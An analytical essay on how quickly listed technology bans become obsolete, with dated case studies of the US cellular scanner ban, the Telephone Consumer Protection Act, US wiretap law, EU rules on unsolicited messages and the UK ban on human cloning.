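# How fast listed technology bans became obsolete, and what that implies for AI prohibition lists

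## When a listed ban counts as obsolete

Many laws restrict a technology by listing what people may not make, sell or do with it. A 1992 United States statute bars radio scanners that can tune to cell phone frequencies. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans the use of AI systems for certain practices, including social scoring. A *listed ban* is a legal prohibition or restriction whose scope depends on a closed list of this kind, and each item on the list is an *entry*.

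Technology keeps changing after a legislature passes a list of bans. Some lists work as intended for decades, while others soon miss conduct that legislators meant to stop or block conduct they had no wish to stop. Measuring how long a list lasted requires a date when it stopped working as intended, and that date depends heavily on the definition of "obsolete".

### Lists and their entries

Entries differ in what they name. A *technique entry* names a way of doing or building something, such as a random number generator in a dialling machine. A *threshold entry* applies above or below a number, such as a computing speed or the length of an encryption key. Some entries name a type of data, such as health records. A *use entry* names a purpose or effect, such as social scoring, regardless of the technology. A list may also include a *catch-all clause*, which extends it to similar things it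 does not name.

One rule can combine several of these. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and telephone services, did this in its *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999). The rules set a threshold by requiring scanners to reject cellular signals by at least 38 decibels. They also required scanners to resist alteration by the user, and gave examples of alterations, such as clipping the leads of a diode or replacing a plug-in chip. The words "include, but are not limited to" before the examples are a catch-all clause.

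Lists appeal to legislators partly because people can check whether a device complies. A manufacturer can test a scanner before production starts to find out whether it meets the 38-decibel limit. Officials can prove a violation from what the device does, without proving what its buyer intends. US law already made it a crime to sell equipment while knowing that its purpose was the unauthorised interception of radio communications, but the House Committee on Commerce reported in *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1998* (1998) that the FCC had enforced that provision only against piracy of satellite television. General wording can also work, however. The same Committee named the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which bans devices "primarily useful" for secret interception, as the main statute in prosecutions for eavesdropping.

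Lists also make bargains easier, because each interested group can ask for its own line or exemption. When the Committee proposed a wider scanner ban in 1998, it promised radio amateurs that they could keep modifying their amplifiers and transceivers within the existing rules, and it did not restrict professional test equipment. A general ban on "eavesdropping technology" would not have given the amateurs that assurance. But because the entries are so precise, each one describes the technology as it stood when the legislators voted.

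### Four ways for a rule to become obsolete

Legal scholars have written about obsolete laws for almost a century, mostly without defining the term. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, searched four databases in English, Portuguese and Spanish and reviewed 62 works published between 1930 and 2024. Twelve discuss defunct statutes that legislatures have not repealed. Thirty-six, most of them recent, discuss rules that change may make obsolete soon after enactment, and ways to delay this, including the much-disputed technique of drafting laws that name no technology. The other fourteen each call a particular rule obsolete and argue for its reform. The few definitions Salvador found were either vague (a rule that "can no longer be justified") or narrow (a rule that costs too much to enforce), so the review compared the cases described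 in the works instead.

On the resulting definition, a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined the assumptions behind it and have thereby made it less likely to produce predominantly desirable social effects. Salvador distinguishes four pathways to that condition:

- **People obey the rule less.** Internet copying made copyright infringement cheap and enforcement expensive.
- **The rule achieves less even where people obey it.** US wiretapping law protected messages in transit, and a court held that email stored on a seized computer fell outside the protection.
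- **The purpose expires.** A Californian provision of 1872 presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child, which spared families a question that nobody could then answer. Blood tests, and later DNA tests, could answer it.
- **The rule does harm in operation.** Under an old doctrine a landowner owned the air above the land "up to the heavens". This cost nobody anything until aircraft arrived, when it threatened to make flying unlawful.

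A rule can follow several of these pathways at once, and one can lead to another, as when people stop obeying a rule because they think it is pointless.

Only the first pathway is close to a question of fact. A researcher can count infringements before and after a new technology spreads, though the cause of any change is open to argument. Judging whether a rule has become less effective requires deciding what it was for, and Salvador points out that participants in the legal system often disagree about this and that official statements of purpose tend to be vague. Deciding that a purpose has expired, or that a side effect counts as harm, also requires a judgment about what is worth having. Two people with the same data on a ban may therefore date its obsolescence years apart without either making a mistake.

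Salvador acknowledges that the review offers no measurable indicators for the four pathways. Its sample also consists of works that use the word "obsolete" or a close relative, so its cases are rules that somebody thought had failed. Forecasters can use it to see how rules fail, but not how often or how soon, because it leaves out the rules that kept working. Bennett Moses (2007) partly offsets this bias by arguing, in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, that legal problems caused by technological change are fairly rare and quite specific. Electric windows, for example, raised no doubt about whether traffic law still applied to cars.

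### Turning obsolescence into dates

To date obsolescence, it helps to start with a narrower concept, the *misfit*, which is a documented case in which an entry or a list misses conduct its makers meant it to catch, or catches conduct they didn't mean it to. A ban is *under-inclusive* if it catches too little for its purpose and *over-inclusive* if it catches too much. Four dates then summarize the history of a listed ban, each with its own standard of evidence.

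Enactment is the day the act became law, as shown in the act itself. If the duties begin later, that date is also recorded. The first misfit is the earliest date on which a court ruling, a report by a legislature or agency, or the official reasons for an amendment documented a specific failure. A complaint from industry or a scholarly article is a reason to look for such a document, but it does not settle the date, because too many people have an interest in calling a law outdated. The correction is the amendment, ruling or repeal that dealt with the misfit, and a failed bill does not count. The end is the day the ban was removed from the law.

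The *time to first misfit* runs from a ban's enactment to its first documented misfit, and the *correction lag* runs from that misfit to the correction. Officials record a failure some time after it begins, so the measured time to first misfit is too long and the measured lag too short. A ban with no misfit so far is a *censored case*, meaning we know only that its lifetime exceeds its current age. These cases have to stay in the count, because counting only the failures would make listed bans look more fragile than they are.

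Under Salvador's definition, a rule is obsolete only if later change undermined it, so a rule that was badly drafted from the start counts as a design failure instead. Both kinds of misfit are worth recording and labeling separately, because forecasters may hope that better drafting will prevent design failures but have to expect obsolescence.

The measured lifetime of a listed ban depends most on what is counted as having failed. Bennett Moses separates two situations that people often lump together as "outdated law". In one, an existing rule wrongly includes or excludes some new form of conduct. In the other, a new form of conduct calls for a rule that does not yet exist. For a list, the first is a failed entry and the second is a missing one. Suppose a ban starts with five entries. In its second year a new product appears and the legislature adds a sixth entry. In its fourth year a court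 finds that one of the original five misses conduct it should cover. Counting every needed change to the list gives a lifetime of two years, while counting only failed entries gives four. Following each original entry separately gives one lifetime of four years and four censored cases, meaning entries that had not failed when observation ended, which makes the ban look much more durable.

Each of these counts is biased, though none is wrong. Counting every addition as a failure makes a list that an agency revises each year look the worst, although it may fit its technology best. If additions never count, a neglected list looks sound as long as its old entries still work on old products. It is safer to keep two records, one for individual entries and one for the list as a whole.

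### The cellular scanner ban of 1992

The first American cellular telephones sent speech as an analogue radio signal. Anyone with a scanner, a receiver that hops between frequencies until it finds a transmission, could listen in. The House Committee counted more than 22 brands of scanner that could pick up the cellular bands. Congress banned these scanners in the *Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1992), which mainly concerned premium-rate telephone lines and became law on 28 October of that year.

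The ban has three entries, all still in the U.S. Code. The FCC must refuse authorisation to any scanner that can receive the cellular frequencies, any that a user can readily alter to receive them, and any that can be fitted with a decoder that turns digital cellular transmissions into audible speech. All three are technique entries, because they describe how the receiver works, not what its owner wants it for. The third shows that Congress was already thinking about digital telephones. The FCC stopped authorising such scanners on 26 April 1993, and manufacture and import had to stop by 26 April 1994. The choice of starting date alone can shift every later figure by up to a year and a half.

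On 5 February 1997, a House subcommittee hearing on cellular privacy opened with a demonstration of how easily somebody could alter a scanner to pick up cellular calls. The Committee's report of March 1998 drew two findings from the inquiry, which belong in separate records. First, the entry on alteration had failed, because scanners on sale were still easy to modify. Second, the list was incomplete. Telephone companies had begun to sell "personal communications services" (PCS), a digital mobile service on other frequencies, and the Committee feared that courts would not read the 1992 wording to cover new technologies.

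By Salvador's test, only the gap over PCS is obsolescence in the strict sense, because PCS was a change in the world outside the statute. Clipping a diode in 1997 required no new invention, and the words "readily altered" had been weak from the beginning.

The FCC corrected the failed entry by *delegated amendment*, a change that an agency makes under powers the legislature gave it. The rules it adopted on 25 March 1999 required manufacturers to make a scanner's tuning circuits inaccessible, so that trying to modify the scanner would probably disable it. They also treated modifying even a single scanner for cellular reception as manufacture. Manufacturers had been able to avoid the earlier rules with receivers that scanned fewer than four frequencies, so the FCC extended its definition to receivers that scanned two or more. The correction lag was 2.1 years from the demonstration to the adoption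 of the rules, or 2.7 years until they took effect on 25 October 1999.

Neither Congress nor the FCC closed the gap over PCS. The Committee's 1998 bill would have added PCS to the list, along with certain paging and business radio services, and would have told the FCC to revise its rules as technology and behaviour changed. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to H.R.514 in Other Congresses* records the bill's referral to a Senate committee as its last action. A second bill, the *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999), passed the House by 403 votes to 3, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 28*, and went to the same Senate committee on 3 March 1999. The Code still carries the 1992 wording. The FCC's amended rules did not cover PCS either, because they defined a scanner as a receiver working between 30 and 960 megahertz, and PCS telephones operate at around 1,900. Given the House vote, lack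 of support can hardly explain the second bill's failure. Both bills needed the Senate to act as well, whereas the FCC could complete its procedure alone.

Meanwhile, the analogue calls that the ban protected were disappearing. According to the FCC, 30 percent of mobile telephone customers were digital at the end of 1998, 51 percent a year later and 62 percent at the end of 2000. The FCC later revised that last figure to 72 percent and reported almost 80 percent for the end of 2001. These figures date the change in security only roughly, because they count digital customers and no official series counts encrypted calls. The House Committee thought digital calls could still be intercepted but were safer, because a device that could intercept them cost $10,000 to $30,000, while a scanner that could hear analogue calls cost about $200. By 2002 the NTIA, which advises the President on telecommunications,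 was calling digital technologies "undeniably" more secure than analogue. The correction of 1999 came late, taking effect only about two months before the FCC's count showed digital customers in the majority.

The end of analogue service has a firmer date. In 2002 the FCC decided that cellular companies would no longer have to offer analogue service after a five-year transition. Its consumer notice, *The Analog Cellular Sunset and Who Is Affected*, said that the requirement ended on 18 February 2008 and that very few analogue-only handsets remained in service. *Last Call*, from ABC News, reported that the service would end nationally that day, affecting owners of old telephones and home alarms and customers in areas with poor digital coverage.

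The scanner rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, with its purpose unchanged, a year and a half after the duty to provide analogue service had ended (*Scanning receivers and frequency converters used with scanning receivers*, 2009). The FCC removed it only as one of 36 provisions struck out together in *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025), adopted on 18 December 2025. The FCC explained in a footnote that the rule protected privacy "from technology that is now obsolete". Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented in part, because the FCC was removing substantive rules by a fast procedure on which it had never consulted the public. The notice of *Delete, Delete, Delete* in the Federal Register (2026) set 27 March 2026 as the effective date unless significant objections arrived, and the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, now shows the section as empty.

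Although the rule is gone, part of the ban remains in the statute. Congress never repealed its instruction to the FCC to make such a rule. The statute also has its own prohibition on manufacture and import, but it covers capabilities "as such capabilities are defined in such regulations", and those regulations no longer exist. It is unclear how a court would interpret the remaining text, and the FCC did not discuss the question in its order.

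The same ban thus has a whole set of lifetimes, all counted from October 1992:

| Meaning of "obsolete" | Event that supplies the date | Date | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less obeyed | Demonstration that scanners were still easy to alter | February 1997 | 4.3 |
| Less effective | House Committee's finding that the ban might not reach new services | March 1998 | 5.3 |
| Purpose expired, early reading | Digital customers in the majority | End of 1999 | 7.2 |
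| Purpose expired, late reading | End of the duty to provide analogue service | February 2008 | 15.3 |
| Harmful in operation | No harm on official record | None | More than 33 |
| FCC rule deleted | Deletion takes effect | March 2026 | 33.4 |
| Statute repealed | Not repealed | None | More than 33 |

Some of these rows are open to argument. The 1997 demonstration could move from the first row to the second if one thinks manufacturers were following the letter of a weak rule rather than breaking it. The two readings of an expired purpose differ over how many people a privacy rule must protect to be worth having, and statistics can't settle that. Besides protecting callers, the Committee wanted to prevent a market in cheap digital scanners, and that second purpose did not expire in 2008. It is hard to know whether the ban helped prevent one, because digital transmission was making eavesdropping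 expensive over the same years.

The evidence for the row on harm is weak because it comes from a scanner hobbyists' forum. Posters in the thread *FCC proposes deleting cellular frequency block rule* said that the old cellular bands now carry only wideband data, which a scanner plays as noise, and that other receivers able to tune to those bands are already sold legally. Still, an overly broad scanner ban would annoy hobbyists most, and these posters did not think they were missing anything.

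When the ban failed to protect callers, an industry association and a House committee spoke for them, and the FCC acted within about two years. Once the ban had no calls left to protect, it stayed in the rules for another 18 years, perhaps because it hurt hardly anyone. A forecaster who measured the life of listed bans by their repeal dates would record 33 years for this one, even though its first documented failure came in its fifth year.

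## Telecommunications: autodialers, wiretaps and unsolicited messages

The scanner ban of 1992 was a short list inside a law about something else. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) is a better test of how wording affects a ban's lifespan, because its entries date from the same day, apply to the same industry and fall under the same regulator, yet some have stayed relevant much longer than others. Congress enacted it on 20 December 1991 in response to a growing number of telemarketing calls (FCC, 2003).

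Two of its entries describe what people now call robocalls: calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, and calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". A caller needs consent to use either to reach a mobile phone or a hospital patient's room, among other places. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

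### The autodialer entry

The Act defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. This defines the entry purely by technique, which suited the machines of 1991 because they generated the numbers they dialled. A machine dialling at random could reach an emergency line, and one dialling in sequence could tie up every line of a business with consecutive numbers.

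Telemarketers then found that calling lists of likely customers was more profitable than calling invented numbers. A *predictive dialer* takes numbers from a database and calls several people at once, timing the calls so that a salesperson comes free at about the moment somebody answers. If no salesperson is free, the person who answers hears silence or a click. In September 2002, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991* (2002) described such systems as "now widely used". The agency had received 757 complaints about autodialers in 1991, and it received more than 1,500 inquiries about predictive dialing alone between June 2000 and December 2001. It asked the public whether a machine that dials from a database was an autodialer.

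The FCC decided on 26 June 2003 that predictive dialers were autodialers (Federal Register, 2003). It reasoned that, with the right software, the same hardware could dial at random, in sequence or from a database, so it had the "capacity" that the definition requires. Its basic function was still dialling without human intervention. The FCC also considered a literal reading absurd, because attaching a database to an illegal machine would make it legal. It added that Congress had expected it to take account of new technology.

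The best date for the first misfit is June 2003, 11.5 years after enactment. Using the 2002 notice instead would give 10.7 years, but the FCC was only asking questions in that notice. The correction lag is formally zero because the FCC described the problem and solved it in the same order, but predictive dialers had already been spreading for a decade.

However, the solution reinterpreted the statute without changing its words. In 2015 the FCC interpreted those words even more broadly. A dissenting commissioner complained in a statement published with the order that it "dramatically expands the TCPA's reach" (FCC, 2015), and in 2018 a federal appeals court set aside the part on dialling equipment. Other appeals courts disagreed about whether a machine that dials stored numbers is an autodialer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021), the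 Ninth and Second Circuits held that it is, while the Seventh and Eleventh held that it is not.

The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid*, decided on 1 April 2021. In 2014 Facebook had texted Noah Duguid several security alerts about an account he had never opened, at a number he had never given the company. Its system took the number from its own records rather than generating it, so the case depended on whether the phrase about a number generator applied only to the verb "produce" or also to the verb "store". The Court held that it applied to both, so Facebook had not used an autodialer.

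The Supreme Court relied partly on grammar. A modifier at the end of a list of verbs normally applies to all of them, and here a comma supported that reading. Justice Alito agreed with the result but distrusted the rule, noting that nobody would think the neck length in a ban on hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet" applied to rhinos. The Court also had a practical objection to Duguid's reading, which would have replaced an under-inclusive entry with one that was far too broad. Any modern mobile phone stores numbers and dials them, so almost every phone would have been an autodialer, and its owner might have owed $500 for an automatic text reply.

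Duguid's lawyers had called the number generator a "senescent technology". The Court did not dispute this and said the TCPA itself might be senescent too, but it held that this did not justify departing from the best reading of the text. It said Duguid's quarrel was with Congress.

According to the Court, Congress found that number generators caused particular problems on emergency and business lines and wrote the definition to match, so the entry was never too narrow. If that is right, the entry still covers what it was meant to cover, but is losing its purpose as the machines disappear. If the FCC was right in 2003 that Congress cared about automated calls to certain kinds of number, the entry has missed the industry's main equipment for more than twenty years. Either way, the ban now applies to something that few telemarketers still do. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in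 narrowing the federal robocall ban*, called the technology "obsolescent".

Plaintiffs looked for a way around the ruling. One argued that a company used an autodialer if a number generator decided the order in which it contacted customers already on its list. The Ninth Circuit's *David Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022) rejected this and held that an autodialer must generate the telephone numbers themselves. Law360's *Focus Turns to Congress as Justices Narrow TCPA Liability* reported that lawmakers who had led a brief supporting Duguid promised to reverse the Supreme Court's decision by statute, but no such law appears to have passed. The FCC's correction lasted 17.8 years, and the gap has now been open for another 5.7 years.

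The practical damage is smaller than these figures suggest, because in 2003 the FCC, as well as using the definition, adopted three measures that do not depend on how a machine picks its numbers. It dealt with silent calls directly by limiting telemarketers to abandoning three percent of the calls that people answered. It banned the use of any technology for "war dialing", the practice of ringing numbers to find out which belong to fax machines. It also set up the national do-not-call registry, partly because predictive dialers had defeated its earlier rule. That rule required people to ask each company separately to stop calling, which they could not do when the line went dead.

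### The voice entry

The ban on artificial and prerecorded voices is as old as the autodialer entry and has needed no change to its wording. On 8 February 2024, when the entry was 32.1 years old, the FCC (2024) announced a unanimous ruling, effective immediately, that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that the ruling covers "current AI technologies that generate human voices", even when a live agent operates the voice. Plaintiffs are already using the Act against AI-generated calls. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action in Texas against a law firm accused of soliciting clients with such calls.

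The ban on artificial voices, like the autodialer entry, names a technique, but one that is harder for telemarketers to replace. They could swap a number generator, a component inside their equipment, for a database without losing anything they wanted, and the person called would notice no difference. That person does hear an artificial voice. The voice also makes robocalls cheap, because nobody has to be paid to talk, so a caller who gave it up would lose the business model. When the Supreme Court dismissed Duguid's warning about a "torrent of robocalls", it pointed out that the voice ban was unaffected.

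The voice entry has needed minor adjustments. The FCC had exempted commercial calls that contained no advertisement, and some companies took advantage by offering free goods or "information" in recorded messages. The agency closed that gap in 2003 by making the exemption depend on the purpose of the call, however the caller described it. The entry may also cover too much. In August 2024 the FCC proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to make their own calls, a group that Congress almost certainly did not mean to restrict. The proposal identifies a risk that the entry will restrict such callers, but does not show that it has done so yet.

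### Text messages and the end of binding interpretations

The 2003 and 2024 rulings were both the FCC's interpretations of an old law, and such interpretations have since lost much of their legal force. Appeals courts for seven circuits had held that district courts must follow the FCC's interpretations of the Act, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025). On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that district courts need not do so. They must now interpret the Act themselves, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

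The dispute behind that ruling was about an ageing entry, the TCPA's ban on unsolicited advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". In 2002 the FCC was already asking whether computerised fax servers meant the rules should be reconsidered, and in 2019 it decided that the ban did not cover online services that deliver faxes as computer files. Courts will now have to decide for themselves what counts as a fax machine.

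Courts have also had to decide whether the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers text messages. The Act lets a person sue after receiving more than one "telephone call" in a year in breach of the do-not-call rules. The FCC and many courts have treated texts as calls, and in *Facebook v. Duguid* the Supreme Court assumed that they were because neither side disputed it. On 14 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that texts are not "telephone calls" under this provision. The plaintiffs had received marketing texts for home sleep tests, some after they had replied "STOP". The court gave the term its ordinary meaning in 1991, when dictionaries defined it as communication by sound, and noted that nobody sent a text message until 1992 (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). It accepted that a term with a fixed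 meaning can sometimes cover new technology.

The court also relied on neighbouring provisions, which use the wider term "telephone solicitation" for a call or message that encourages somebody to buy something. It presumed that Congress chose the narrower "telephone call" on purpose, according to Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026). So within a single subsection, the term that names a purpose easily covers text messages, while the term that names a channel does not.

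Other courts disagree. The First, Second, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits have held that texts are calls, the Ninth as recently as January 2026. A district court in Louisiana reached the same conclusion, according to *When Is a Text a Call?* (Backman and Taub, 2026). Cooley thinks the Supreme Court may take up the question. *Steidinger* also does not change the autodialer and voice provisions, and the laws of Indiana and Wisconsin expressly mention text messages. The FCC still regulates texts. Its latest rules on withdrawing consent, in effect since 25 November 2026, apply to "an informational call or text message", according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

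If *Steidinger* counts as a misfit, it came 34.6 years after enactment. The misfit is disputed, since four circuits see no gap. New technology can hardly explain the timing, because texting had been commonplace for two decades before the ruling. Judges had changed how they read statutes and how far they defer to regulators. An entry can therefore fit for decades because a regulator reads it broadly, then fail without any new invention. The AI voice ruling could fail the same way in principle, but the risk is smaller in practice because any reader in 1991 would have considered a computer-made voice "artificial".

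### US wiretap law

The federal wiretap ban, Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, became law on 19 June 1968. It prohibited intercepting private conversations and defined interception as the "aural acquisition" of their contents, which meant the eavesdropper had to hear something. This definition covered almost everything people then said over a telephone line, but not copying a stream of data.

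The limit mattered little until computers began to exchange messages. In October 1985, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* that the law protected electronic mail weakly or not at all. The first misfit therefore came 17.3 years after the law was enacted. Congress amended the law a year later with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 21 October 1986, which changed the definition to "aural or other acquisition" and added a category of "electronic communication".

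The same Act introduced a new weakness by protecting calls on cellular telephones but excluding the radio link between a cordless handset and its base unit. In 1986 an ordinary AM radio could pick up some cordless phones, and Congress did not want to criminalise people who overheard their neighbours by accident. That reason weakened as cordless phones became more common and harder to overhear, and in May 1991 a task force convened by Senator Patrick Leahy recommended protecting cordless calls. Congress removed the exclusion on 25 October 1994 in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. The exclusion had lasted 4.6 years before its first documented misfit, and Congress took another 3.4 years to correct it.

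Six days later, a federal appeals court exposed a different gap in the 1986 text. In March 1990, Secret Service agents had seized a computer from Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher of role-playing games. The computer ran an electronic bulletin board and held 162 messages that their recipients had not yet read. In *Steve Jackson Games v. United States Secret Service* (1994), the Fifth Circuit held that the agents had not "intercepted" the messages. Congress had included storage in its definition of a wire communication, which covers voice, but not in its definition of an electronic communication. The wiretap law therefore protected stored voicemail more fully than unread e-mail.

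Salvador's review treats this case as an example of obsolescence, but it is a doubtful example under the dating procedure. A separate part of the 1986 Act protects stored messages less strictly, and the publisher won damages under that part. The court concluded that Congress had intended the two levels of protection. On that reading, the entry worked as intended, and the objection is to the policy Congress chose. Congress later removed the difference between voicemail and e-mail in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 by lowering the protection of voicemail.

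The part on stored messages also became outdated. It requires the government to get a warrant for a message stored for 180 days or less, but above that threshold a subpoena is enough. In 1986 storage was expensive, and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Webmail later made it normal to keep messages indefinitely. In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant regardless of a message's age, but the bill died in the Senate, as the bill to widen the scanner ban had in 1999.

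### Unsolicited messages in the European Union

European legislators began with a similar list. Directive 97/66/EC of 15 December 1997 required member states to allow direct marketing by automatic calling machine or fax only with the recipient's prior consent. For all other means, each state could choose between requiring consent and letting people opt out.

The 1997 directive's list omitted e-mail. The European Commission proposed adding it on 12 July 2000, 2.6 years after the directive, and the change became law exactly two years later in Directive 2002/58/EC. The list's two entries still worked, but without e-mail the list as a whole did not. Junk e-mail was already a familiar nuisance in 1997, so the omission looks more like a design failure than obsolescence.

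The legislators worded the new entry more broadly than the old ones. "Electronic mail" in the 2002 directive means any text, voice, sound or image message sent over a public network that the network or the recipient's device can store until the recipient collects it. The definition does not mention mail servers or addresses. The directive's preamble counted SMS messages as e-mail from the start, so European courts avoided the dispute that now divides American courts. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the entry to advertisements that a free e-mail service displayed in users' inboxes among their real messages (*StWL Städtische Werke Lauf a.d. Pegnitz*). The legislators had to extend the older entry on calling machines in 2009, from automated "calling" systems to automated "calling and communication" systems.

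In January 2017 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the whole directive. It would have dropped the list and required consent for direct marketing to individuals over electronic communications services in general, with some exceptions. Parliament and the member states never agreed on a text. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, partly because it foresaw no agreement and partly because the proposal was itself out of date. The 2002 list, as amended, is still law.

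### Which entries lasted

| Entry | Kind | Enacted | First misfit | Years | Correction | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCPA: random or sequential number generator | Technique | December 1991 | June 2003 | 11.5 | FCC reading of June 2003, lost in April 2021 | 0, then open again |
| TCPA: artificial or prerecorded voice | Technique | December 1991 | None | More than 34 | None needed | – |
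| TCPA: "telephone call" in the right to sue | Technique | December 1991 | July 2026, disputed | 34.6 | None | Open |
| TCPA: "telephone solicitation" | Use | December 1991 | None found | More than 34 | None needed | – |
| Wiretap law: "aural acquisition" | Technique | June 1968 | October 1985 | 17.3 | October 1986 | 1.0 |
| Wiretap law: exclusion of cordless phones | Technique | October 1986 | May 1991 | 4.6 | October 1994 | 3.4 |
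| Wiretap law: electronic messages, without storage | Technique | October 1986 | October 1994, disputed | 8.0 | None | Open |
| EU: calling machines and fax only | Technique | December 1997 | July 2000 | 2.6 | July 2002 | 2.0 |
| EU: electronic mail | Technique, broadly defined | July 2002 | None found | More than 24 | None needed | – |

The label "technique entry" covers both the best and the worst of these entries, so it predicts little on its own. The entries that failed early described a part of the system that engineers or marketers were free to change: where a dialler gets its numbers, how a handset communicates with its base, or which machine delivers an advertisement. The voice, e-mail and solicitation entries have no misfit on record. The first two describe what the recipient gets, and the third describes the sender's purpose. Senders cannot easily change either and still get what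 they want.

Nine entries from three laws are too few to establish a rule, and they are not independent, since the drafters of the European e-mail entry had seen a narrower list fail. Their definition is also ten years younger than the American phrase "telephone call", which had also shown no problems at that age. How long a definition lasts also depends on how fast the technology changes. "Aural acquisition" was about as narrow as a definition could be, but it lasted 17 years because telephone lines carried little except voices for most of that time.

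## Biotechnology: cloning, gene editing and forbidden experiments

In 1990 the British Parliament banned one method of cloning humans. A little over six years later, a team in Scotland announced that it had cloned a sheep by a different method.

### A ban on one way of cloning

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* became law on 1 November 1990. It forbids creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the regulator it set up, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). It also lists activities that no licence can authorise. The original four were keeping an embryo beyond about 14 days, placing one in an animal, using one in circumstances that regulations prohibit, and "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from a person or another embryo.

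The fourth entry banned cloning. The nucleus contains almost all of a cell's genes, so an embryo that received another person's nucleus could grow into a genetic copy of that person. The entry was very specific for one that banned a technique, because it named both the operation and the kind of cell involved.

The scientists who made Dolly the sheep used an unfertilised egg instead. They replaced its nucleus with one from an adult sheep, a method known in British law as *cell nuclear replacement*. An unfertilised egg is not an embryo, so the ban did not cover this method. Dolly also cast doubt on the licensing rule, because the Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and a cloned embryo is never fertilised. According to *What is a human embryo?*, definitions of this type became obsolete in February 1997, when *Nature* published the article on Dolly's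 birth.

The government thought the Act covered cloned embryos. Its lawyers had advised in 1997 that a court would follow the Act's purpose, which was to regulate embryos, and would not dwell on the word "fertilisation". On that view a cloned embryo needed a licence like any other, and the HFEA would refuse one to anybody who wanted to produce a cloned child. The health minister Lord Hunt explained this to the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60*, 2001). In the same debate Baroness Knight pointed out that a former Attorney General, a former chairman of the Bar and a member of the HFEA had warned that the Act did not cover cloned embryos.

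The ProLife Alliance, which opposed embryo research, took the question to the High Court and won. On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane held, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), that an embryo produced without fertilisation fell outside the Act. He acknowledged that the government had a "powerful case" but followed the Act's literal wording. As Lord Hunt told the House, anyone in Britain could for the moment create a cloned embryo, for research or to produce a child, without regulation under the Act.

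### The emergency statute and the appeal

The British government appealed against the ruling and, without waiting for the outcome, introduced a bill within a week, partly because an Italian fertility doctor was promising to clone a child. According to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), the bill reached the House of Lords on 21 November, passed its remaining stages there on 26 November, passed all its Commons stages on 29 November and became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling.

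The new Act made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The drafters avoided the words "cloning" and "cell nuclear replacement". Lord Hunt said that such terms meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science, and that the aim was to keep every unfertilised embryo out of the womb, however it was made. Baroness Knight pointed out that the bill did not stop anyone from placing a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, or from exporting one. She also doubted that it covered an embryo made from a human cell and an animal's egg. The bill did not address research, which the government left to the appeal.

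On 18 January 2002 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the High Court, according to the ministerial answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 30 January 2002 vol 379 c418W* (2002). Research on cloned embryos had therefore been unregulated for 64 days. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, dismissed the ProLife Alliance's further appeal on 13 March 2003. The judges adopted a *purposive reading*, interpreting the words according to what the legislature was trying to achieve. As summarised in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), they held that "where fertilisation is complete" specified when an embryo's protection began and did not limit which embryos the Act protected.

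The Alliance also argued that if cloned embryos did fall under the Act, the ban on replacing a nucleus must apply to them too. The judges rejected this as well, this time reading the Act literally, because the new technique used an egg. *Never mind the law on cloning*, a commentary from the British genetics charity PET, admits that reading one provision strictly and the other loosely looks contradictory. It defends the outcome by arguing that Parliament wanted to prevent cloned babies but had never opposed creating embryos for research. As a result of the ruling, the HFEA could license research cloning, but the one provision written to stop cloning did not apply to the only method anyone was likely to use.

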